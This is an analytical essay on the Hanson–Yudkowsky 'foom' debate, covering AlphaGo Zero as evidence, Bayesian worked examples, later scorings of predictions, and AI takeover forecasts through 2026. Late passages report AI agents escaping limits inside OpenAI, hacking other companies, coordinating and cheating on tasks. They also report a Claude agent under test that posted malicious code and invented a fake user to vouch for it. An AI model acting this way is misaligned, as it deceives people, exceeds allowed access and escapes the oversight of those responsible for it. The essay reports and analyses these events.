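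One commenter thought differences like that between 1% and 5% hardly mattered, because even a 1% chance of human extinction is alarming. A hundred times MIRI's budget would be $175 million, or 54 cents per person in the United States. Another commenter, who took foom seriously, replied that if all such scenarios together had only a 1% chance, they would deserve little attention, because the world has too many problems that are more likely. On the second view, the difference between 1% and 5% could matter a good deal.

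### From N tools to N + 1

Hanson's first critic agreed that Yudkowsky had no conclusive argument, but called the result weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view and complained that Hanson treated it as "essentially zero evidence". Hanson answered that he was treating it as the difference between having *N* and *N* + 1 simple general tools, and asked whether the critic thought it was stronger evidence than that.

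Hanson had always expected more such tools, since he thought general ability would need a great many. If both views made the next tool about equally likely, the Bayes factor is close to 1. They would still disagree about how much progress the tool represented. One more large insight is a tenth of the way if ten remain, as Yudkowsky had guessed, but a thousandth if a thousand remain. But they already held those estimates, and finding one tool doesn't show which is right.

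The critic then argued from the size of tools instead of their number. If AlphaGo Zero's method gave a bigger advantage on a wider range of tasks than any earlier tool, later tools might be bigger still. Hanson didn't think it did. He had a good case on range, because people use sorting and linear regression in almost every field, while the new method had mastered only one game by October 2017. But the critic's argument was better than counting tools, since an unusually broad tool would be more likely if Yudkowsky were right.

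A commenter called PDV would have taken Hanson more seriously if Hanson had shown any sign of changing his position since 2008, and wrote that giving weight to his reply now would be "double-counting". This is a fair objection to relying on Hanson's authority, because if he would have dismissed any result, his dismissal of this one carries no information. His arguments still have to be judged separately.

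Another reader found it hard to see how the result could favour Hanson at all. The best answer is in a comment that is almost certainly Hanson's, since it defends his claim about one more tool in the first person. It compares the discovery to a big terror attack. Such an attack is technically evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent or more harmful, but every day without one is slight evidence of the opposite, and even at a constant rate a big attack will happen now and then. Likewise, the discovery of a big tool is weak evidence that big tools matter more than people thought, but the discovery and all the quiet days before it may together be "an evidential wash".

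### A worked example

Neither man said how often he expected such tools, so the rates here are invented. Suppose Yudkowsky's view expects a major general tool every two years on average, and Hanson's expects one every four. Over five years, the expected number, *λ*, is 2.5 on the first view and 1.25 on the second. If tools arrive at random and independently, the chance of exactly *k* of them is

*λ*ᵏ · e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

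| Tools found in five years | Chance on Yudkowsky's view | Chance on Hanson's view | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.287 | 3.49 to 1 for Hanson |
| Exactly one | 0.205 | 0.358 | 1.75 to 1 for Hanson |
| Exactly two | 0.257 | 0.224 | 1.15 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| Exactly three | 0.214 | 0.093 | 2.29 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| At least one | 0.918 | 0.713 | 1.29 to 1 for Yudkowsky |

The second and last rows can both describe the same five years, but they favour different men. "At least one" favours Yudkowsky because it also covers two, three or more tools, which are more likely on his view. It is the right description for someone who has heard of AlphaGo Zero but doesn't know what else happened. Someone who has searched the whole period and found nothing else should use the exact count. That count favours Hanson, because they would expect to find two or three tools if Yudkowsky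 were right, and they found one.

The same numbers can quantify the terror-attack comparison. Each new tool doubles the odds on Yudkowsky's view, because his view implies that tools appear twice as often as Hanson's does. Each year without one multiplies those odds by e^(−0.25), or about 0.78, so about 2.8 such years cancel one discovery. On these assumptions, the reader was right that the discovery itself could only favour Yudkowsky, and Hanson was right that a period containing it could favour neither man, or even favour Hanson.

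Under Bayes' rule, the probability-weighted average of a person's possible future confidence levels must also equal their current confidence. Suppose someone starts with 50% confidence in Yudkowsky's view. A year with at least one new tool should raise that to 64%, and a year without one should lower it to 44%. The chance of a year without one is 69%, so the weighted average is still 50%. Someone who raises their confidence after every success but doesn't lower it after years without one will grow more confident in Yudkowsky's view over time, whether or not it is true.

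These figures depend heavily on the rates. According to a comment on *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, people are unsure of such parameters, so they have to average over the possible values, and the answer can be very sensitive to how they do it. If Hanson's view is evenly split between one tool every four years and one every fifty, its chance of exactly one tool in five years falls from 0.358 to 0.224, and the factor in his favour shrinks from 1.75 to 1.09. If the two views expect tools equally often, every row of the table becomes 1 to 1, which is close to Hanson's claim.

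### One data point or several

The commenter jprwg thought AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence because it was a single data point. Another reader replied that the same techniques had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games. This reader considered AlphaGo Zero more like a third or fourth data point, "still not conclusive" but starting to look like a pattern. In the table, counting three existing tools instead of one changes the odds from 1.75 to 1 for Hanson to 2.29 to 1 for Yudkowsky.

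The three successes are not independent, though. They all came from deep neural networks, and AlphaGo Zero's residual layers came directly from image recognition. Someone who counts techniques instead of achievements might therefore count only one. But a technique that works on photographs, video games and Go is much broader than one that works only on Go. Counting it once therefore supports Hanson's view of how often such tools appear, but weakens his view of how big they are.

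One reader noted that "AlphaGo Zero" can mean either the trained network, which plays a single game, or the whole apparatus, which learns to play. Under the first meaning, people worked for years to build something narrow, but under the second they built a method that can learn many tasks, one at a time. AlphaZero supported the second description two months later, though it still needed a separate network for each game.

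How unusual a result looks also depends on the period it is compared with. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a "lump" that did not fit a picture of perfectly steady progress by all teams, but did fit the unevenness of the previous 70 years of computing. He recalled a blog post, perhaps Brundage's, which found that progress in Go looked unusual when plotted against time but normal when plotted against the computing resources used. He also remembered booms of excitement about AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, when people pointed to demonstrations of things machines could not do before. If impressive demonstrations come along regularly while AGI is still far off, one more is weak evidence that AGI is near.

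Hanson's evidence that large innovations matter little overall varied in strength. He said that in every academic field, even mathematics, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. But citations are a doubtful measure of ability, because a paper that makes a system ten times better need not attract ten times as many citations. His other example was the performance of the best locomotive since about 1800, where the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. This example is more persuasive because, by his own reasoning, large jumps should be easiest to see in a single product.

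### A result that neither man predicted

Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo, and he took this as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own was. He also mentioned losing money on bets against how fast it would improve, but he may have meant only that he would have lost money if he had bet.

A failed prediction does not by itself spoil the comparison with Hanson. If Yudkowsky's view gave the result a 10% chance and Hanson's gave it 5%, the result still favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. But a surprise to both men may also point to a view that neither of them held. Suppose some third view had made the result much likelier:

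| View | Probability before | Chance of the result on this view | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | 45% | 10% | 42% |
| Hanson's | 45% | 5% | 21% |
| A third view | 10% | 40% | 37% |

The result here favors Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's but still makes Yudkowsky's view slightly less probable than before. One real candidate for the third view is that simple learning methods become powerful with enormous computing power. This view doesn't fit on Yudkowsky's line between his view and Hanson's, because it is closer to Hanson's on the importance of computing power and closer to Yudkowsky's on the simplicity of the design.

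The other difficulty is that neither man had written down a probability for such a result in advance, so each had to work out afterwards what the two theories implied. Yudkowsky prefaced his account of Hanson's position with "As I recall and as I understood". On that account, a program like AlphaGo Zero should not have existed, so the Bayes factor was large, whereas on Hanson's own account a narrow tool could always make quick progress, so the factor was close to 1. Working out what the theories implied mattered more than the arithmetic, as the title of *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* suggests.

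According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson himself argued that people cannot tell a theory that really explains past events from one they have adjusted to fit them, and should therefore rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions. His explanation of what he had meant in 2008 deserves suspicion for the same reason. But it has some support from March 2016, before AlphaGo Zero, when he wrote in *How Different AGI Software* that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference to one product, although "big lumps are rare". He therefore did not invent the exception to deal with AlphaGo Zero, though he was responding to the first AlphaGo.

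A defender of Yudkowsky later gave a more careful account of what the Go programs were evidence for. Yudkowsky's case had never been that impressive technology would arrive before AGI. It was that several possible obstacles to a foom were not real, and the defender listed five:

- People might already be near the limit of intelligence.
- AI might have no simple, widely useful improvements left to find.
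- An AI might depend on slowly accumulated human culture as much as people do.
- Success at one task might bring an AI no closer to success at others.
- Many different AIs spread across the world might think as well together as a single mind.

This makes the result relevant to a foom without any self-improvement, but it also limits the effect. If each of the five obstacles independently has a 50% chance of being absent, the chance that all five are absent is 3.1%. A result that raises one of the five figures to 60% raises the combined chance only to 3.75%, and one that raises all five to 60% raises it to 7.8%. AlphaGo Zero was good evidence about simple improvements, at least in Go, but much weaker evidence about culture and about success across different tasks.

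Zvi, who had commented on Yudkowsky's essay, took up a similar question in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others’ Models* (2017). He was responding to another essay, in which Yudkowsky described asking a panel of AI experts for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. The experts hesitated, which Zvi thought was reasonable because the question was hard, nobody could be expected to have an answer ready, and a wrong answer would be embarrassing. He also argued that many sensible views about AGI imply almost nothing about the next two years. On such views, a surprising success at Go or poker mainly shows that those games were easier than people had thought. Machines might be well suited to clearly defined contests with a compact description and a huge number of possible continuations.

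A commenter objected that anyone could dismiss any achievement by calling the problem easy, and that someone who ignores AI's successes but moves their AGI forecast later after its failures violates conservation of expected evidence. The second objection is correct, but the first is too strong because Zvi had described the class of easy problems, so people could test the explanation. It held for chess and shogi but works much less well for language models, which became useful at tasks with no compact description and no clear winner.

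### What would change their minds

Hanson asked mostly for data. In 2016 he wanted a data set of software projects. In 2019 he asked for precise figures on the size of advances in algorithms and AI, weighted by the importance of each advance and field, so that people could see whether the pattern was changing. He said the most obvious thing that would change his view was a large innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. By that standard, the residual layers in AlphaGo Zero should have counted as some evidence, although only from a narrow system.

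He would also have taken notice of a major difference in design between human brains and those of other primates, such as extra machinery for abstract thought, which people seem to use in ways that other animals do not. But everything he had read suggested that human brains have the same parts in different proportions.

Hanson also proposed tracking automation across about 800 kinds of American job. Workers had rated how automated their jobs were on a scale of one to five over 20 years. Hanson found that 25 mostly mundane variables predicted half of the variation, that the pattern had hardly changed, and that greater automation had almost no effect on wages or the number of employees. A break in these patterns would have suggested that something new was happening. He admitted that the data measure AI's actual effects, not its extreme possibilities. A foom that began inside one laboratory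 might not show up in the data until it was too late.

Yudkowsky asked people to look for evidence against the "world-wrecking assumption", but that test could count only against Hanson. Yudkowsky's essay named no result that would count against his own position. The closest he had come was in 2008, when he conceded that a smooth rise to average human ability would count against it.

Readers of Hanson's post were more specific. The commenter jprwg had named findings about the complexity of brains and AI systems, and another reader proposed a test that could count against foom. In that test, researchers would work hard on networks that rewrite their own weights and architecture as they run. If they saw no large improvements, that would suggest that self-improvement adds little. Someone asked how to tell a change of weights from a change of architecture, which is much the same as the old difficulty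 of separating "content" from "architecture".

A third reader, unsure about the speed of takeoff, listed four findings that would point to a fast one:

- The ability to make a scientific revolution is a general skill, and not mainly a matter of being in the right place at the right time.
- People differ at economically important tasks mainly because some learn better from trial and error, and not because they draw more on human culture.
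- Computers need much less information than people do to find patterns in research.
- The speed of human thought is a serious bottleneck in important research, taking up, for example, 90% of the time.

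## Who changed their mind, and how the debate has since been scored

Few people have said that AlphaGo Zero changed their mind about foom. Nine people left 17 comments under the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay between 2017 and 2021, and none reported switching sides because of the program. Yudkowsky mentions twice in the essay that others had already drawn the same conclusion, but he doesn't name them.

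### Reactions in 2017

Hanson's view did not change, but Yudkowsky moved further from it because he now thought progress could be abrupt even without self-improvement.

Zvi Mowshowitz commented that he was "super impressed and scared" in some ways but found the result "cool but not scary" in others. He thought Go was extremely hard but oddly well suited to the method, because players can see everything they need to know on the board and every game has a clear winner. He expected the method to work on chess with almost no changes. He especially wanted to see how it would play the opening, which he thought would show whether inherited chess knowledge was worth anything.

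AlphaZero's win at chess did not change the mind of the commenter gjm, who attributed it largely to extra processing power and concluded that it was "still (just about) consistent" with the idea that chess programs play best without a neural network. That was defensible in 2017, but Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, and the program became much stronger on ordinary processors.

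Peter McCluskey had moved towards Hanson because of Henrich's book on social learning, not because of AlphaGo Zero. He knew both arguments, and in his comment he still raised the evidence from human evolution against the evidence from Go.

The clearest report of a change in Yudkowsky's favour came years later, when a commenter recalled taking AlphaGo as a sign that Yudkowsky was more correct than Hanson and having "updated pretty heavily on it at the time". The commenter was recalling AlphaGo in general, and several more years of AI successes may have coloured the memory. The same discussion contains the opposite view, that deep learning contradicted both men's models and is "mostly orthogonal" to the line between their positions.

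These few comments cannot show how opinion shifted in general. They come mostly from readers of a site that Yudkowsky founded, and people whose views stayed the same had little reason to write.

### Yudkowsky's claims to have come out ahead

In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that, judged by later events, he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate". He thought AlphaGo and AlphaZero had surprised people with Hanson's outlook, whatever they said afterwards. He argued that people can always find in hindsight a quantity that had been rising smoothly, but that this doesn't help if nobody knew beforehand which quantity to watch.

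Yudkowsky made the claim during a long argument with Christiano, who asked him to back it with bets. Christiano offered to forecast almost anything, including test scores, AI companies' revenue, machine translation and self-driving cars. He argued that if Yudkowsky's outlook described the world better, Yudkowsky should win some of these bets before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky replied that both would extrapolate straight lines in the short run. He summarised his view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply".

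That reply makes Yudkowsky's claim to be ahead hard to assess. If his view predicts ordinary trends until the very end, those trends are not evidence for or against it. He had not predicted AlphaGo, so he could claim at most that Hanson's view had done worse.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast they disagreed on, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now put the chance that Yudkowsky is the more reliable at about 67%. But the question was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world.

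Yudkowsky also named two people who had made bold and correct predictions. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had expected deep learning to work and had set out to conquer Go. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had expected that just adding more layers would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei's success fits poorly with Yudkowsky's 2008 position, because it came from using much more computing power, which Yudkowsky had thought far less important than good algorithms.

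### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's record in response to "Death with Dignity", a post in which Yudkowsky treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel worried that many readers were adopting this estimate because of who had written it. He listed earlier predictions by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident, and concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

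Garfinkel thought Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight. But he did not think Hanson had done well overall, because Hanson had praised Cyc and expected too many separate modules. His main complaint was that the arguments for a team in a basement taking over the world had never been strong enough to justify believing in it firmly. He added that nobody seemed to have built anything significant on the design for general AI that Yudkowsky had worked out in the 2000s.

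One person replied that it was amazing to see anyone look at a decade of deep learning and find Hanson strongly vindicated. Another, an alignment researcher, called a mixed record "the price of entry" for work in a new field. He argued that most people with cleaner records had never made a large claim that could turn out to be wrong. He also thought it counted strongly in Yudkowsky's favour that so many people concerned with AI risk had moved towards his views.

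Garfinkel answered the last point with an analogy. Suppose someone in 2020 had given a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates but kept them much closer to zero than to 50%. The forecaster would have drawn attention to a real danger but might still have been badly overconfident.

This is a good answer, and it applies to AlphaGo Zero too. Researchers who took rapid AI progress more seriously after 2017 were moving closer to Yudkowsky's view, but they could do so without accepting that one project would leave all others behind. Garfinkel's method was weaker, because he had openly chosen the examples that looked worst for Yudkowsky, and these could not show how often Yudkowsky was wrong. He later admitted that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky, and that he should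 have explained how he picked the examples.

### A review of the predictions

In 2023 a writer called 1a3orn tried to avoid that problem by working from a single source, the collected foom debate. In the resulting review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn looked for predictions that events had since tested. For each one, 1a3orn considered whether someone who had believed Yudkowsky or someone who had believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened.

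| Prediction, as Yudkowsky would put it | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Hand-written databases such as Cyc are not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky was right |
| AI will arrive before emulated brains | Yudkowsky looks right, but both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson was right |
| Improvements to one AI project will seldom help another | Hanson was right |
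| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson was right |
| Human knowledge matters little, given the right architecture | Too unclear to call |
| Simple architectures will work across many fields | Too unclear, and Yudkowsky may never have predicted it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Depending on how they weighed the topics, readers might reasonably think that Hanson and Yudkowsky had done about equally well or that Hanson had done much better.

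Hanson leads three to two on the five clearer predictions, but the lead depends on how they are counted. 1a3orn's review describes the fourth as a mirror of the third, since both are about whether gains spread from one AI to another. Counting them as one would make the score two all. 1a3orn also thought that weighting Cyc heavily might bring the two men level, but considered the prediction about computing power slightly more important.

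1a3orn discussed AlphaGo Zero under the sixth prediction, and accepted that it is some evidence for Yudkowsky if his position is simplified to "human content is crap" and Hanson's to "human content matters a lot". Language models were evidence for Hanson, so 1a3orn left the question open. Their success since 2023 has shifted the balance towards Hanson.

The last prediction comes from Yudkowsky's discussion with Ngo. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. He took this to mean that general ability needs no special part for each task, and he thought GPT-3 had proved him more than right. 1a3orn searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" without finding the argument. The nearest passage says that an AI as good as people at biology research would need a whole mind, able to learn many other jobs. That is a prediction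 about the breadth of the AI's abilities, not the simplicity of its design. However, a search for three words could miss a paraphrase, and Yudkowsky may have made the argument somewhere else.

### Objections to the review

Readers disagreed most about whether AIs can exchange what they have learned. 1a3orn had pointed out that developers can merge two image generators by averaging their numerical weights. Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* replied that this usually works only if the two networks began as copies of the same one. One thought the point should go to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and discard the old one. Others mentioned that hobbyists were already training small models on text written by GPT-4. DeepSeek later did this on a large scale with R1's output. This strengthens Hanson's side, although the receiving model still has to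 learn from the text.

Another reader thought 1a3orn had misunderstood the fourth prediction, and Yudkowsky was indeed mainly considering changes that an AI makes to its own code. Better transformers help every company, but this does not directly test the prediction, because people still publish and install them.

One commenter recalled Epoch AI estimates that algorithms were improving faster than hardware was growing. Another thought algorithms accounted for about half of progress in the models most favorable to Yudkowsky. Even a half share would contradict his expectation that algorithms would dominate.

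In the discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky attributed the reliance on huge computing power to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". 1a3orn found this very convenient, and noted that Yudkowsky had since called for international limits on large GPU clusters. If Yudkowsky still thought algorithms were the key, 1a3orn argued, such limits would push researchers towards the work he feared. But Yudkowsky might still think so and favour limits on chips simply because governments can find chips more easily than ideas.

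One commenter would have awarded the prediction about human knowledge to Hanson, since the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people. The commenter considered game-playing programs an exception, but one that researchers had mostly established before the debate began. TD-Gammon, for example, had learned backgammon by playing against itself in the early 1990s, so both men could have allowed for such programs in 2008. AlphaGo Zero showed that self-play worked on a much harder game, which is less surprising than finding that it worked at all.

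Several readers doubted that anyone could score the debate. One compared the two men to astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that later look like correct predictions. This reader suggested that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after its date has passed, it may never have been a forecast. Another reread the book and thought Yudkowsky came off better despite a few major mistakes, such as his contempt for large, simple neural networks. A third dismissed the whole review as a product of hype about language models, an objection that has turned out to be poor.

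1a3orn also concluded that Hanson's preference for ideas with a record of successful predictions had served him better than reasoning from brain evolution had served Yudkowsky. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on very few cases, and Hanson praised Cyc despite this preference.

### The case for a small team, restated

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made a new case for a sudden jump by a small team. He expects a different kind of AI, which learns more like a brain, to overtake language models. He thinks that once this kind of AI begins to look impressive, very little further research will be needed to reach superintelligence. If he is right, the enormous cost of language models is not evidence against foom, because the AI that makes the jump will not be a language model.

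Byrnes was answering Christiano, among others. Christiano had written that the original debate was about whether a small group could quickly explode and take over the world. AI projects had since become billion-dollar efforts, and he thought the idea of nine people taking over looked "even more improbable and crazy than it did then". He thought the question now was whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion, which he called a different game. That would take about five doublings, starting from a company that already made up a noticeable part of the world economy.

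Byrnes at first wrote that Christiano had counted Yudkowsky's scenario of a small group building superintelligence in a basement as a failed prediction. A reader objected that Christiano had not quite said so, and Byrnes changed the text to say that Christiano saw the scenario as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. The correction matters because nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the prediction is still untested. Large companies built the best systems of 2026, which makes Yudkowsky's scenario less likely without ruling it out.

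The main weakness of Byrnes's argument is that almost nothing that happens to language models can count against it until the new kind of AI appears. It also faces a newer difficulty, because the large companies now use AI for much of their own research. If a simpler and more powerful method exists, a small team would have to find it before they do.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson since 2023

Yudkowsky has gone from wanting to build a self-improving AI to wanting governments to stop anyone from building one. In 2006 his institute, then called the Singularity Institute, was asking for money to create such a system. In August 2025 he and five co-authors published *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a long statement of the danger. They wrote that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and that they would not rule it out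 within a year or two.

In 2017 Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to argue against Hanson's views on knowledge and competition. Bensinger and colleagues instead use it in their statement to argue that progress does not stop at human level, because programs spend little or no time at the level of top professionals before passing them. They write that within a year Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing a match against the best. Yudkowsky's essay had said two years. Counting from the Fan Hui match to the end of AlphaGo Master's online games gives about 15 months.

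This argument is close to an older one of Yudkowsky's, that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from simpler minds to the village idiot. Some readers think evidence from games counts against it, because programs usually move fairly steadily through the whole range of human skill, and quick progress overall does not show that the last part was unusually quick. Go supports this objection, since programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. But Go also supports a weaker claim that matters more for safety, that the final part can be over before people have prepared for it.

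In September 2026 Yudkowsky, his co-author Nate Soares (who posts as So8res) and Duncan Sabien published a post reviewing the year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. The post, which has the same title (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), describes groups of AI agents that escaped their limits inside OpenAI in May and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. The agents coordinated, cheated on tasks and tried to acquire resources. These events only partly fit the 2008 argument. The agents came from one company, as in Yudkowsky's picture, but many of them acted together, and they were dangerous without first redesigning themselves.

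Hanson restated his position in March 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by someone who shares Yudkowsky's worries, quotes him as expecting the world economy to enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster instead of every fifteen years. Doubling every three months would multiply output by 16 each year, compared with growth of about 4.7% a year at the fifteen-year rate. Hanson was therefore still forecasting an extraordinary change, but one that spreads through the whole economy and takes hundreds of times longer than a foom of one or two weeks.

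In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and wanted to produce the "authoritative followup" to the 2008 exchange. In *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira says he can usually reconstruct a guest's whole position in advance, but found this much harder with Hanson, whose position rests on many separate claims and studies that support one another. This helps explain why AlphaGo Zero changed Hanson's mind so little, since he could give up one claim and still have reason to hold his overall view. It also makes it hard to say what evidence would refute that view.

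People often describe Hanson and Yudkowsky as opposites on the danger of AI, partly because the two define doom differently. 1a3orn initially reported that Hanson put the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky above 99%. 1a3orn softened the comparison after one commenter recalled Hanson giving about 30% for human extinction within a year of human-level AI, and another noted that Hanson can regard a future in which AIs replace people as good, while Yudkowsky would call it doom. Hanson restated his position in 2023, before AI agents were doing much AI research, so the restatement does not show what he thinks of the events of 2025 and 2026.

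### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano, who had defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky, said in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and had just joined OpenAI's board at the time of the lectures.

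He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", as people do today. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he added that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change or soon after.

Christiano estimated several different probabilities that month. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for an actual takeover. If both figures cover the same period and a takeover requires that level of ability, they imply about a 30% chance that such an AI would take over once it existed. Mowshowitz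 (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's longer-term view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

A gradualist can believe all this without accepting foom. Christiano's "slow" takeoff of 2018 meant that weaker AI would transform the world before stronger AI arrived, which could still happen soon and quickly. His definition of a takeover also refers to AI systems in the plural. Hundreds of thousands of AIs from several companies could take over together, even if none of them outgrew the others. People would then have lost control even though Hanson's arguments about sharing and competition were correct.

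His worry about control also comes from training, and would remain if progress were smooth, because an AI that learns to satisfy whoever is grading it may learn to deceive them without any sudden leap in ability. Field describes his example of a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. The agent posted malicious code on a public site, and when the software's maintainer got in its way, it invented another user to vouch for the code.

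Even so, the warning brings Christiano closer to Yudkowsky than he was in 2018. Christiano had expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. If output had grown by 3% a year for three years, it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth to complete the doubling. So if superintelligence did arrive within a year, it would probably come before the economic boom he had expected to precede it, as Yudkowsky predicted. Christiano had always given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, however, so this view doesn't contradict his earlier one.

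Christiano's advice also depends on one of Hanson's main points, that AI projects will leak. Hanson had expected leaks to keep any project from getting too far ahead, but Christiano fears they would force everyone to keep racing. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, Patel reports, he thinks China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and slowing down would then be too risky for the leading companies.

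Zvi was only partly scared in 2017 but now largely shares the alarm. In *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026), he wrote that AI was "advancing scary fast" and that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not.

### The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil

Jane Street, which hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate in 2011, planned a new panel on the same question for October 2026. Its advertisement in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) lists four speakers, who do not include Hanson or Yudkowsky. Two of the four, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, also met on Patel's podcast in November. Kokotajlo had commented on Yudkowsky's essay in 2020 and later helped write the forecast *AI 2027*. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

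Their main disagreement, as Patel (2026) presents it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, is about a "software-only singularity". Erdil described this as a loop in which computing power and, roughly, real-world data stay fixed, but better AIs use them more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude, and the result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil said he disagreed with Christiano on the same point.

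This is Yudkowsky's old feedback loop, now centred on computing power. Ten years of progress in six months is a speed-up of 20 times. Even if AI did all the researchers' work instantly, a speed-up that large would be possible only if waiting for experiments had taken no more than 5% of the original time. Better algorithms could shorten the experiments, but the speed-up would then depend on how much improvement algorithms alone can provide. Yudkowsky blamed the need for huge computing power on the limitations of human researchers. AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips would be a fair test of that explanation.

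Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate after that, and weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly". If they did, accumulated human content, which Hanson had stressed, would matter less. Erdil thought the evidence was still too weak for that much confidence, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

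The old question of locality was less prominent. Patel's list of eleven topics includes China, a possible pause, and how AIs would treat people, but not whether one company would outgrow the rest. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on far more than he had thought. Both thought that even the lower probability was high enough that governments need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty on superintelligence.

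Kokotajlo and Erdil ended with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. Erdil expected robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed, and AIs to beat any of the tens of thousands of video games sold on Steam, an online shop.
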